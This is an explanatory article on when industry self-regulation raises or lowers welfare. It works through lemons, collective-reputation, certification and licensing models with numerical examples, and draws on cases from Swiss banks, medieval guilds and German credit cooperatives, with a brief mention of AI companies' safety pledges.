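# Industry self-regulation: when it improves welfare and when it fails

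## What is industry self-regulation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Industry self-regulation means that the firms in an industry, or a body they control, write the rules for the industry's conduct and usually enforce them. Advertisers, accountants, doctors, stockbrokers and chemical companies have all regulated themselves, some under close government supervision and some under almost none. Three of the largest AI developers now plan to do the same through a standards body free of government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

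*Self-Regulation* (Ogus 1997), a survey of the law and economics literature, explains that lawyers and economists usually use "self-regulation" to mean a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that leads firms to results they would not reach by acting separately. The everyday sense is broader and includes any firm that sets its own quality standards. Collective constraint is needed only where suppliers do not compete, buyers do not know what they are getting, or other people are harmed. Otherwise, a firm that ignores its customers' wishes will lose them.

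### The forms it takes

Schemes differ in who writes the rules, who enforces them and whether a firm can stay out. The fourth row of the table covers the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a body run by or for an industry's members that sets rules for them and can investigate and punish them.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | Can a firm stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single firm's pledge | The firm | The firm | Yes, and it can usually withdraw the pledge later |
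| Trade code | A trade association | The association, if anyone | Yes, by leaving the association |
| Certification club | The club or its sponsors | An assessor who checks each applicant | Yes, but it forgoes the badge |
| SRO with delegated legal power | The SRO | The SRO, with the law behind it | Only by leaving the business |
| Self-regulation under government oversight | The industry, subject to official approval | The industry, the regulator or both | It depends on the statute |

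Responsible Scaling Policies are pledges by individual AI companies to add safeguards as their models become more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, classifies them as self-regulation, though they are a borderline case under Ogus's definition. Responsible Care is a trade code for the chemical industry. The management scholar Andrew King recounts in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that industry leaders wrote the code after the deadly 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, and made agreeing to it a condition of membership in their trade association.

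The privacy scheme of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, works as a certification club, in which a business earns its certificate by showing that it follows a common code on moving customers' data across borders. Joining is voluntary, but the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) notes that the promises a firm makes when it joins must be legally enforceable. FINRA is the standard American example of a self-regulatory organization with delegated legal power. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes it as funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Australian telecommunications is an example of self-regulation under government oversight. The main industry association takes the lead in drafting codes of practice, and the national regulator can register a code only after consultation with the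 public, consumer representatives and the competition authority.

These categories overlap. FINRA, for example, answers to a government commission and so belongs partly in the last row. Government oversight of the self-regulator itself, rather than of its members, is called meta-regulation, although Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses the word for any deliberate effort to induce firms to write their own internal rules. Other writers prefer a scale. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, adopts one that runs from tacit schemes, in which public authorities have little explicit role, to schemes that exercise statutory powers. Ogus adds a second scale for legal force, which runs from binding rules, to codes that apply unless an offender can show that some other conduct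 met the same goal, to norms that members enforce through ostracism, to standards that a firm may ignore.

How well self-regulation works depends a good deal on whether firms can stay out of it. From 1985, the Direct Marketing Association in the United States kept a list of people who did not want sales calls. The association could punish only its members, and even they could choose whether to take part. The government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

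### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A seller usually knows more about a good than the buyer does, and a firm knows more about its own costs and risks than a regulator does. Economists call such knowledge private information when it is relevant to a trade or a rule and the other side cannot observe it.

When buyers can't judge quality before they buy, the harm depends on the type of good. With an experience good, the buyer learns the quality after use, so a bad restaurant gradually loses its customers. Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances*, a study for the Australian Treasury, gives the examples of insurance, accountancy and medicines, where a single wrong choice may do the buyer serious harm. With a credence good, the buyer may never learn the quality at all. A patient who recovers cannot tell whether the drug was responsible, and a motorist rarely knows whether the old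 part needed replacing, so the prospect of repeat custom does little to discipline the garage.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how private information affects a market. Its example is used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. In a slightly rescaled version, suppose that the quality, q, of the goods sellers own is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller values a good at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q. There are more buyers than goods.

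If everyone can see quality, every good is sold. Each sale creates a gain of 0.5q, and since average quality is 0.5, the gain averages 0.25 per good. This gain is the total surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the price, plus the price minus the seller's cost (here, the value to the seller of keeping the good).

Now suppose buyers can see only the average quality of the goods for sale. If every good were on offer, the average would be 0.5, and a buyer would pay at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At that price, owners of goods better than 0.75 keep them. The remaining goods average 0.375, which makes them worth about 0.56 to a buyer, and at that price more owners withdraw. This continues at every price. At any price p up to 1, the goods on offer range from 0 to p and average p/2, so a buyer values them at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than p. Trade disappears and the surplus falls from 0.25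 to zero, even though every lost sale would have left both parties better off. This is adverse selection, in which better sellers withdraw and the worst are the keenest to trade, because buyers cannot tell them apart.

Akerlof let quality run from 0 to 2, so the loss in the original paper is 0.5 per car. He interpreted this loss as a measure of the cost of dishonesty. A cheated buyer loses money, but the larger loss may be the honest business that never takes place.

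The paper contains no minimum quality standard, and adding one changes the result sharply. Suppose a standard keeps every good with quality below 1/3 off the market. At a price p between 1/3 and 1, the goods on offer range in quality from 1/3 to p. Their average quality is (1/3 + p)/2, and a buyer values them at 1.5 times that, or 0.25 + 0.75p, which exceeds p at every price below 1.

| Price | Worth to a buyer, no standard | Worth to a buyer, standard at 1/3 |
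|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.813 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Buyers therefore bid the price up to 1, where even the owner of the best good is willing to sell. The goods on sale average 2/3 in quality and are worth exactly 1 to a buyer, so the price holds. Two-thirds of all goods are sold, with an average gain of 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 on each, so the surplus is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or 0.222, compared with 0.25 under full information. The difference of 0.028 is the surplus the excluded goods would have added if buyers could have recognised their quality.

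The whole surplus of 0.222 goes to the sellers, since buyers pay exactly what the average good is worth to them. That gives the industry a motive to set such a standard itself. It also doesn't need a law to ban the worst goods. If buyers can recognise a seal that only goods above 1/3 carry, trade in the unsealed goods collapses by the same logic as before, and the outcome is identical. A laxer standard of 0.2 produces a surplus of only 0.08, because the price settles at 0.6 and the better goods go unsold.

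All this assumes that whoever awards the seal can see quality and reports it truthfully. Owners of the worst goods have the most to gain from slipping past the check. At a price of 1, the owner of a good worth 0.1 gains 0.9 by getting in, while the owner of a good worth 0.9 gains 0.1. Adverse selection can therefore ruin the club as well as the market. Tasman Asia Pacific warn that some firms may seek membership in order to continue disreputable practices. They suggest vetting applicants and watching members closely afterwards, as the accountants' bodies do with minimum qualifications and periodic quality reviews.

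Monitoring members also matters because real firms choose how much care to take, whereas the example treats the quality of each good as given. A firm that cuts corners unseen keeps all the savings, while the price barely changes because it depends on average quality. This is moral hazard, and an entry test does not prevent it. Akerlof saw that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to the group, so each member has a reason to leave the effort to the rest. In accounting, clients cannot easily tell a competent practitioner from an incompetent one, so one bad accountant damages the reputation of all of them, which gives the profession a reason to police its members.

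### Harm to people outside the trade

Pollution poses a different problem. The buyer of a chemical may know exactly what is in the drum and be happy with it, while people downstream from the factory bear a cost that neither buyer nor seller has counted. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the trade. A market with this kind of externality does not collapse and may even do very well, so its sellers lack the pressure that drives used-car sellers towards a common standard.

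Tasman Asia Pacific argue that firms' incentive to self-regulate depends on how large a cost they impose on others, and especially on how much of it falls on other firms in the same scheme. King describes tuna and lobster fishermen in Port Lincoln, Australia, who bore most of the cost of one another's overfishing. When they all limited their own catches, profits rose and the fishery recovered. Tasman Asia Pacific expect much less from self-regulation when the cost falls on the rest of the community, unless the people harmed can exert pressure through the courts or a boycott.

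A standard that solves the buyers' problem can make the outsiders' problem worse. In the example above, suppose that each sale does harm worth 0.4 to outsiders. The standard at 1/3 allows two-thirds of the goods to be sold again, which causes harm of about 0.267 but gains buyers and sellers only 0.222. Welfare, meaning total surplus minus harm to outsiders, would have been higher with no sales. Praise from customers is therefore poor evidence about a scheme's effect on everyone else.

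### The usual case for and against

Firms' greater knowledge causes the problem that regulation is meant to solve, but it is also where the argument for letting them regulate themselves begins. Ogus presents this argument as a question of delegation. A legislature that has decided to regulate needs someone to draft the rules, look for breaches and punish them cheaply. An industry body already has the technical knowledge. Its dealings with members are likely to rest on mutual trust, which helps most in a field such as advertising, where nobody can define good behaviour precisely and an adversarial regulator may do more harm than good. Its rules are less formal, so it can amend them faster and more cheaply. The industry also normally pays the running costs, whereas taxpayers fund a public agency.

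Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that government will never have the time and resources to regulate every problem. There may be no government with the authority to regulate trade across borders.

Some of these advantages are weaker than they seem. As the OECD observes, firms can pass the costs of a scheme on to their customers, so it is unclear who ultimately pays. The industry's expertise may also be less useful when firms have reasons not to share it.

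The case against self-regulation is that firms judge themselves. A regulator is said to be captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates, and Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". An industry normally has to lobby a legislature for favourable rules, but it doesn't need to if the legislature delegates the rule-making to it. Akerlof raised a similar worry in 1970, that private institutions which arise to deal with uncertain quality can become concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own".

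One such consequence is rent, income above what a competitive market would allow. A professional body that controls licences can keep newcomers out. It can forbid advertising as undignified, which may spare clients some useless searching but also prevents them from comparing prices. It can insist on a higher quality than clients would choose to pay for. The studies Ogus collects, most from before 1990, allow for the cost of training and still find strong evidence of rents among eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists. The results are less conclusive for architects and several medical professions. Some scholars doubt the whole explanation. The economist Barry Weingast found that many professional restrictions seem to use up rents, and suggested that their real function is to reassure a public that cannot assess the service.

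That evidence concerns prices and entry. People also fear that firms will be lenient when they judge themselves, and the evidence has little bearing on that. McEntaggart and colleagues give the example of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors and is run partly by doctors. Critics have faulted its handling of conflicts of interest and its failure to ensure that doctors stayed competent after qualifying; since 2012 doctors have had to renew their licence to practise every five years. Yet the council also sets the standards for medical training, and it is hard to see who could do that without the profession's help.

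Ogus's remedy for rents is to end the monopoly and let several self-regulators compete, so that buyers can choose the combination of price and standards they prefer. This works only if buyers can tell what each body's certificate is worth and their purchases harm nobody else. Otherwise the bodies compete by lowering their standards, and both original problems recur among the regulators instead of the firms. Government can instead ratify or supervise what a single body does, but the supervisor then depends on that body for information.

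Ogus also reviews a proposal by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite to do without the collective body. A public agency would negotiate separate rules with each firm and enforce them itself, and it would impose cruder, standard rules on any firm that refused to cooperate. This would be expensive to administer, and Ogus thinks the expense is justified only where the firms are large and differ enough to need different rules.

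## When can firms' own standards raise total surplus?

In the used-car example, a seal restored most of the lost surplus, but only because someone could see quality and reported it truthfully. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, ask whether sellers could do this themselves, since each would like to carry the seal and skimp on quality. They find that a group of sellers can keep its seal reliable when one member's cheating harms the others enough, and they calculate how large that harm must be.

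### The market without a club

The model has N islands with one firm on each. A firm chooses its quality, q, once, before trading starts, at a fixed cost of q². It then sells for two periods, and buyers learn the quality only by using the good. Between the periods, a share λ of each island's people move unexpectedly to another island, where they know nothing about the local firm.

Buyers' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to y. Each buyer also has a reservation quality, below which the good is useless to them, and these are spread evenly from 0 to r. A person buys one unit if their income exceeds the price, p, and the quality they expect, q, exceeds their reservation quality. The share of people who buy is therefore (q/r) × (y − p)/y.

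The price that brings in the most revenue is y/2 whatever the quality, and revenue in each period is then qy/(4r). If buyers can see quality, the firm maximises two periods' revenue less its cost, qy/(2r) − q². Its best choice is

q = y/(4r).

If buyers can't see quality, first-period revenue depends on what they expect and not on what the firm does. The same goes for second-period revenue from newcomers. Only the share 1 − λ who stayed put respond to the real quality, so the firm maximises (1 − λ)qy/(4r) − q² and chooses

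q = (1 − λ)y/(8r).

This quality is half the full-information level even if nobody moves, and zero if everybody moves. Buyers expect no better. If y = r = 1 and half the people move, quality falls from 0.25 under full information to 0.0625, the share of people who buy in each period falls from 12.5% to about 3%, and the firm's profit falls from 0.0625 to 0.027. The price stays at 0.5, so buyers lose too. The firm would like to promise the higher quality, but buyers have no reason to believe it.

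### Why members would expel a cheat

The firms can now form a club before they choose their quality. Members can check one another at a cost of k per firm. Before trading starts, the club expels any firm that falls short of its quality standard, and buyers can see who belongs. The standard that maximises members' profits is y/(4r), which is the full-information quality.

With the same numbers as before, and leaving out the fee k, a firm's position is as follows.

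| Firm | Quality | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest member | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Cheat who stays in the club | 0.0625 | 0.098 |
| Cheat whom the club expels | 0.0625 | 0.027 |

Cheating pays handsomely unless the club acts, so everything depends on whether the other members will bother. Their reason is that a cheat's disappointed customers take their distrust with them when they move. A share λ of those customers leave, and λ/N of them turn up at each other member's door. They have concluded that the badge means nothing, and expect only the quality of a firm without a club. Each honest member therefore loses

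(λ/N) × (y/4r) × [y/(4r) − (1 − λ)y/(8r)] = λ(1 + λ)y²/(32Nr²).

It is worth paying k to prevent this loss only if k is smaller. Rearranging gives the condition for the club to hold:

λ(1 + λ) > 32Nk(r/y)².

Mobility enters the condition twice because, when more people move, more of them spread the distrust and firms without a club offer worse quality, which makes each distrustful customer a bigger loss. Since λ can't exceed 1, the left side can't exceed 2, so there is a largest possible club for any monitoring cost. With y = r = 1 and k = 0.005, the right side is 0.16N.

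| Number of firms | Right side | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.860 |
| 12 | 1.92 | 0.973 |
| 13 | 2.08 | no club can hold |

When the condition is met, total surplus can more than double. With two firms and half the people moving, it rises from 0.028 to 0.065 per firm after the fee, and both buyers and firms are better off. A regulator with the firms' knowledge could impose the same standard by law, so the argument for the club depends on the firms knowing more than the regulator.

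This condition is much stricter than requiring that a club benefit its members. Before the fee, a club adds (1 + λ)²y²/(64r²) to each firm's profit. In the example this is at least 0.0156, three times the cost of monitoring, and it does not depend on N. Thirteen firms would all be better off in a club but still couldn't sustain one, because each compares the cost of monitoring with its own small share of the damage. Compulsory fees would help, because a club that pooled them could compare the cost of monitoring one firm with the damage to all the other members together, and N would almost cancel out.

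A club of firms also fails where customers don't switch between firms. Quality in such markets is only about half what it should be, but customers cheated by one member never go to the others, so the other members have no reason to care about the cheating.

### The Swiss regional banks

Gehrig and Jost had in mind an association that Switzerland's small regional banks founded in 1971 to defend their position against the big national and cantonal banks, which were expanding into rural areas. It was meant to cut costs by sharing services and to strengthen public confidence. But people already thought of Swiss banks as safe, and the association never set up a board to monitor its members' standards.

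In 1991 the Spar- und Leihkasse Thun, a regional bank with about a billion francs, went into liquidation and the Federal Banking Commission withdrew its licence. The failure hurt the image of Swiss banks, especially the association's members. The association then created a board of examiners to set business standards and audit compliance, with expulsion as the penalty.

Thun's failure harmed other members, as the model requires, but the harm spread differently. In the model, distrust spreads only when a customer moves house, whereas people who had never banked at Thun learned of its failure. A public failure reaches every member's customers at once, so a larger membership does not dilute the damage the way it does in the formula. Large clubs may therefore be easier to sustain against highly public failures than against corner-cutting that few people notice.

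Gehrig and Jost also suggest that their condition explains why self-regulation is more prominent in Swiss banking than in American banking. The United States has many more local banking markets, and Swiss banks have international clients who can easily switch between them. These facts are consistent with the explanation, but the two countries' banks differ in many other ways, and comparing only two cases can't show which differences matter.

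### How a group's reputation lasts

In the Swiss case, the association began monitoring only after its name had suffered. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, gives a reason to think this may be too late. His example is a workers' cooperative, but he applies the argument to any group that chooses its members and can exclude them. Buyers see the average quality of the group's past work but not which member did it. Some members always do good work, some never do, and the rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, do whatever pays. The group expels members whose bad work it discovers.

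Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of recruits always do good work, 20% never do and 50% are opportunists. In each period, 5% of members choose to leave, and the group has a 10% chance of detecting any member who has ever done bad work. After allowing for the chance of leaving, income next period is worth 0.9 times as much as income today. Buyers value a good item at 1 and a bad one at 0.

If opportunists do good work, 92% of the group's output is good and it sells for 0.92. If they don't, it sells for 0.55. Expulsion costs a member that income, so it deters more when the group has a good reputation. Opportunists will then do good work if the effort costs them less than 0.44, but when the reputation is bad, they will do so only if it costs less than 0.26. For any cost in between, the same people under the same inspections can settle into a self-sustaining reputation that is either good or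 bad.

Tirole also shows, in a related model of corruption, how a single period in which everyone misbehaves can have lasting effects. Those people then have spoiled records and little reason to reform. Outsiders can't tell newcomers from older members, so they suspect the newcomers too, and if it will be a long time before anyone trusts them, newcomers don't gain from honesty either. A short crackdown doesn't repair the damage. Tirole calls this asymmetry an example, not a general result, but it suggests that a club should set up its monitoring while its reputation is still good. A group that has lost its reputation may have to replace all its members to recover, including the honest ones.

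Chaserant and Harnay find that lawyers, like accountants, gain from policing one another, even though clients also learn something about individual lawyers by word of mouth.

### When firms compete

In Gehrig and Jost's model, each firm is alone on its island. They expect that if firms competed on the same island, quality without a club would be even lower and the need for a club greater, because competition cuts the revenue that pays for quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that price competition can also defeat a remedy economists had relied on, which is for customers to abandon any firm that cheats them.

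Suppose a good item costs 6 to make and a bad one 4, and money next period is worth 0.8 of money now. A firm that cheats by selling bad items as good ones saves 2 per item once, then loses its customers permanently. Honesty is worthwhile only if the firm expects to earn at least 0.5 per item in every later period, which has a present value of 2. The lowest price that supports good quality is therefore 6.50. The premium over cost has to be higher if a firm's sales fluctuate, because the firm gains more from cheating in an unusually busy period.

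Suppose one firm now cuts its price to 6.20 for a single period. Buyers can trust it, because it still expects to earn 0.5 on each later item by staying honest. If enough of the customers it attracts stay, the cut is profitable. But every rival has the same incentive, so the price can't stay at 6.50, and at a permanently lower price no firm has a reason to make good items. Kranton proves that under these conditions high quality can't be a stable outcome unless firms can keep prices up together. The result depends on new customers staying. If they would leave after one purchase, the firm would earn more by cheating them. Buyers would expect this, so the price cut would attract no one.

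Free entry can have a similar effect. *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality* (Creane and Jeitschko, 2012) gives an example in which ten sellers, half of them good, each get a price of 2.25. An eleventh seller would push the price down to 2.03, below the good sellers' cost of 2.20. The good sellers would then leave, and the price would fall to 1.50 or less. The eleventh seller foresees this and stays out, so the first ten keep making a profit that looks like a cartel's.

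This makes it hard to tell a club that protects quality from one that protects income. Medieval guilds did both. Kranton describes German butchers' guilds that forbade members to mix worm-eaten meat into sausages, and guilds across Europe that banned work after nightfall and limited the number of apprentices in a shop. Limits on working hours and apprentices can support quality rules, but buyers pay for them. A study of American optometrists that Kranton cites found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of their services. Whether an advertising ban raises total surplus depends on how much buyers value the quality they would otherwise lose.

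### Rival clubs

If firms compete, Gehrig and Jost expect more than one club to form, with a strict club whose members charge more and a laxer one whose members charge less. Buyers could then choose between them, much as Ogus hopes, provided they know what each club's badge stands for. Kranton's account of guilds is less encouraging. Where members of different guilds made the same product, the guilds and the public complained of shoddy work and fraud, and governments often had to rule on which guild could make what.

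German credit cooperatives quarrelled in the same way. *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* (Evans and Guinnane, 2005) describes two associations of these small banks, a mainly urban one begun in the 1850s under Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch and a rural one associated with Friedrich-Wilhelm Raiffeisen. Schulze-Delitzsch argued that the public saw all cooperatives as alike, so a failure among Raiffeisen's would hurt his own. His group campaigned for compulsory audits, and an 1889 law required one every two years, usually by the associations' own auditors. Each side kept complaining about the other's low standards.

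Evans and Guinnane doubt that one group's complaints about another's bad work usually justify common rules. If buyers can tell the two groups apart, and one group's costs reveal nothing about the other's, then bad work in one gives buyers no reason to distrust the other. A shared standard can still help when buyers switch groups between purchases. A group with its own auditor gains only from the customers who come back to it, whereas under a shared standard good work in either group brings customers back to both.

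The improvement from having one auditor instead of separate ones can be large. Suppose a good item is worth 10 to a buyer, a producer's first three units cost 4 each and the fourth costs nothing, and money next period is worth 90% as much as money now. Each group's cost of achieving high quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 18. With separate auditors, a group chooses high quality if its cost is below 9, which happens half the time. With one auditor, both groups have high quality if their average cost is below 14.4, which happens 92% of the time.

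But the public has to believe that the auditor will hold the costlier group to the shared standard. Evans and Guinnane show that this belief is reasonable only if the groups' costs do not differ too much (in the example, neither can be above 18) and unit costs fall as output grows. Good work in one group then brings the other more customers, whom it can serve cheaply, so the other group also gains more from good work. If unit costs are constant, the auditor does best to treat each group separately. Buyers know this, so the merger changes nothing.

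Small groups gain most from merging, and so do groups for which quality is expensive, at least when costs are evenly spread, as they are here. This is adverse selection again, now among clubs, because the groups most eager to share a badge are the ones that a large, low-cost association least needs as partners.

### Clubs and outside certifiers

An outside certifier could replace the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and it would have no members to protect. But Mysliveček (2008), in *Comparing Certification and Self-regulation*, finds that a for-profit certifier has a different fault. In his model, both bodies can test quality perfectly and at no cost. The certifier sets a standard and a fee to maximise its fee income, while the SRO sets a standard to maximise its members' total profit and has no reason to charge them.

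A fee is a transfer from firms to the certifier, but it also keeps some firms out of the market, which prevents sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. The best fee is therefore zero, which is what the SRO charges. But when the SRO sets its standard, it considers the effect on its members' prices and costs and ignores the effect on how much buyers gain beyond the price they pay. So neither body can be relied on to set both the fee and the standard correctly.

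Mysliveček calculates the standards in two numerical examples that differ only in the cost of producing quality. The total surplus in each follows from his formulas.

| Example | Who sets the standard | Standard | Fee | Share of consumers who buy | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Certifier | 0.43 | 0.12 | 7% | 0.012 |
| First | SRO | 0.41 | 0 | 13% | 0.016 |
| Second | Certifier | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.19 |
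| Second | SRO | 1.73 | 0 | 25% | 0.22 |

The SRO does better in both examples. In the first, it comes very close to the best possible outcome. In the second, the best outcome is the certifier's standard without the fee, which would serve half of all consumers and produce a surplus of 0.25.

This comparison is with a certifier that uses its monopoly power. Like the SRO, a non-profit certifier that wanted only to certify as many firms as possible would charge no fee, but under fairly mild conditions it would set a lower standard. Mysliveček also concedes that assuming perfect tests may make self-regulation look better than it is, because other models suggest that an SRO finds it harder to enforce its rules when tests are unreliable. He expects self-regulation to work better where experts can judge quality easily.

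### What breaks the club

In Gehrig and Jost's model, club members see one another's quality perfectly. Real inspections make mistakes, and they suggest that a club would then expel any firm whose measured quality fell below some threshold, at the risk of expelling honest firms too. The profits in their model determine how accurate the inspections must be. In the example, a cheat who stays in the club gains 0.035 compared with honesty, and an expelled cheat loses 0.035. These amounts are equal for any λ, so expulsion deters cheating only if the club catches more than half of all cheats. An honest firm expelled by mistake loses twice as much, 0.070, because it has already paid for quality that newcomers won't believe in. The chance that a cheat is caught must therefore exceed the chance that an honest member is expelled by at least 50 percentage points.

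Poor inspections also shrink the club. If they catch only 60% of cheats, members get 60% of the benefit for the same fee, and the largest possible club in the example falls from twelve firms to seven.

Creane and Jeitschko point out that trade and professional bodies often certify inputs, processes or qualifications instead of inspecting quality. A bar exam, like any entry test, doesn't measure the care a lawyer takes afterwards.

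Buyers must also be able to tell when a firm has cheated them. With a credence good, they may never find out. They then have no reason to distrust other members, who lose nothing by leaving the cheat unpunished, so the club fails however many people move. Gehrig and Jost offer financial services as a good example of their model, but they admit that clients can't easily tell bad advice from bad luck. The model fits a bank's solvency better than the quality of its advice, since everyone notices when a bank fails.

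Expulsion works only if buyers hear of it. If they go on treating an expelled firm as a member, it keeps the profits of cheating, and buyers' distrust still hurts the honest members. In Kranton's account, guilds in fourteenth-century Fez displayed defective goods on a pillory with the maker's name, and the whole city soon knew whom to avoid. In the model, the club expels a cheat before anyone has bought from it, so there is no scandal to announce. A club that discovers the cheating later has to admit that people were wrong to trust its badge, so it may prefer to keep quiet.

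Finally, the model leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. As with the used cars, a standard that revives trade also multiplies any harm that each sale does to them. With two firms and half the people moving, the club quadruples sales, and harm worth more than about 0.2 per sale would lower welfare. The members would have no reason to take this harm into account, because people who were never customers would not carry distrust from one firm to another.

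## Will an industry set its standard too high or too low?

Gehrig and Jost's club chose a standard that suited both its members and their customers. Unlike most standards, a stricter one there raised quality without reducing the number of sellers, because each firm had an island to itself. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) showed that a minimum standard can raise total surplus when buyers can't see quality, but that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

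### Leland's argument

The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the model, which is Akerlof's market with doctors in place of used cars. Doctors' quality, q, runs evenly from 0 to 1. A doctor of quality q could earn R(q) in other work, and better doctors could earn more. Patients can't tell doctors apart, so all doctors charge the same price, p, which depends on the average quality of those in practice and on how many there are. At any price, the doctors who practise are those with the poorest alternatives, which means everyone up to some quality q*. Their average quality is q*/2, and the market settles where the best of them is only just willing to stay:

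R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*).

This q* is too low. If a slightly better doctor joined, the extra treatment would be worth about what that doctor gave up to provide it, and every other patient would gain from the higher average quality. Nobody pays the doctor for raising the average, so the doctor stays away.

A minimum standard, L, removes the worst doctors. Average quality rises to (q* + L)/2, patients will pay more, and the higher price attracts better doctors. In this model a low enough standard always raises total surplus, but as the standard rises further, the loss of treatment eventually outweighs the improvement in quality. A standard helps most where buyers care a lot about quality, where they don't cut back much when the price rises, and where extra quality is cheap to supply. According to Healthcare Economist, medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third.

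The profession judges the standard differently from society because a shortage of doctors raises the price of every remaining treatment. For society as a whole, that increase only moves money from patients to doctors. The price increase is largest where patients don't cut back much in response, which is also where a standard can do the most good.

### An example

Suppose there are equal numbers of sellers and buyers. Sellers' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and costs nothing to produce. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a good is worth t × q to its buyer. Buyers know only the average quality on sale.

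With a standard at s, a share 1 − s of sellers remain, and their average quality is (1 + s)/2. Their goods go to the buyers who care most about quality, whose tastes run from s to 1 and also average (1 + s)/2. Total surplus is therefore

(1 − s) × (1 + s)/2 × (1 + s)/2 = (1 + s)²(1 − s)/4.

The price is what the least keen of these buyers will pay, s(1 + s)/2. The industry's revenue, which is all profit here, is

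(1 − s) × s(1 + s)/2 = (s − s³)/2.

| | Standard | Sellers left | Price | Total surplus | Industry revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best for total surplus | 0.333 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Industry's choice | 0.577 | 42% | 0.455 | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.070 |

If buyers could see the quality of each good, the best goods would go to the keenest buyers and total surplus would be 0.333, compared with 0.25 when buyers can't see quality and there is no standard. The best standard closes a little over half of that gap. The industry sets its standard too high, but total surplus is still higher than with no standard. However, the industry's standard is not far below 0.618, and any standard above that would leave total surplus below 0.25.

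A small increase from the best standard shows why the industry overshoots. If the standard rises by 0.01, buyers who still purchase gain 0.0022 from the higher quality and those who drop out lose 0.0022, so total surplus barely changes. The industry loses 0.0022 in sales, but gains 0.0011 because its goods are better and 0.0044 because they are scarcer. The increase is profitable only because of the gain from scarcity, all of which buyers pay through higher prices.

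Without the scarcity, the industry would prefer a standard below the best one, because the price reflects only what the least keen buyer would pay for better quality. In the used-car example, all buyers valued quality equally and sellers already captured the whole surplus, so the standard that suited sellers also maximized total surplus.

### When excluded sellers can still practise

The industry in the example has lost 58% of its members at its chosen standard. In *The self-regulating profession*, Shaked and Sutton (1981) analyse the welfare effects of a self-regulating profession and ask what changes if a "para-profession" offers a lower-quality version of the same service. Licensed conveyancers, who handle house sales in Britain alongside solicitors, are one such para-profession.

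Suppose the excluded sellers in the example may trade, as long as buyers know which group each seller belongs to. Their price stays at zero, because there are as many sellers as buyers and the buyer who cares least about quality places no value on it. But they give buyers an alternative, so the price the profession can charge falls from 0.455 to 0.289. Buyers' surplus rises from 0.070 to 0.189, and total surplus rises from 0.263 to 0.311.

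The profession would now do better to lower its standard to 0.5, which is also the level that maximizes total surplus when both groups can sell. The two levels would not match exactly under other assumptions, but the reason for the improvement is general. Unlike a licence, a certificate tells buyers who passed without keeping failed applicants out of the market. Leland accepted that certification would probably be better than licensing where it is practical.

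The profession's revenue falls from 0.192 to 0.125, so it has good reason to object. Evans and Guinnane note that British doctors opposed letting nurses perform procedures previously reserved for doctors, and lawyers opposed licensed conveyancers. Both argued partly that poor work by the newcomers would damage the professions' reputations, much as Schulze-Delitzsch had complained about Raiffeisen's cooperatives.

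Evidence on whether professions set their standards too high is mixed. Stephen and Love's (1998) survey of research on the legal profession cites an estimate by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets that American professionals earned rents of 15% to 110% between 1929 and 1936. Other studies found fewer lawyers and higher incomes in states that didn't recognise other states' lawyers. But a 1995 study by Lueck, Olsen and Ransom found more lawyers per head in states with lower bar exam pass rates, the opposite of what one would expect if hard exams kept numbers down. It also found lower fees where pass rates were higher, which does fit the theory.

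Producers' income alone doesn't show whether a standard is too high. Evans and Guinnane point out that incomes would rise after licensing whether it made customers more trusting or only reduced competition. In the example, the industry's revenue rises from zero to 0.148 even at the best standard. Sales are more informative. If sales rise along with the price, as they did in the used-car market, buyers must value the product more than before. If sales fall, the standard may be too high, but it may still do some good, as the standard of 1/3 does here.

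### Do standards help buyers at all?

In the example, every standard makes buyers worse off. Even the buyer who cares most about quality gains only 0.444 at the best standard, compared with 0.5 without one. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, argue that buyers as a group will lose in any profession whose skill is scarce enough and in high demand.

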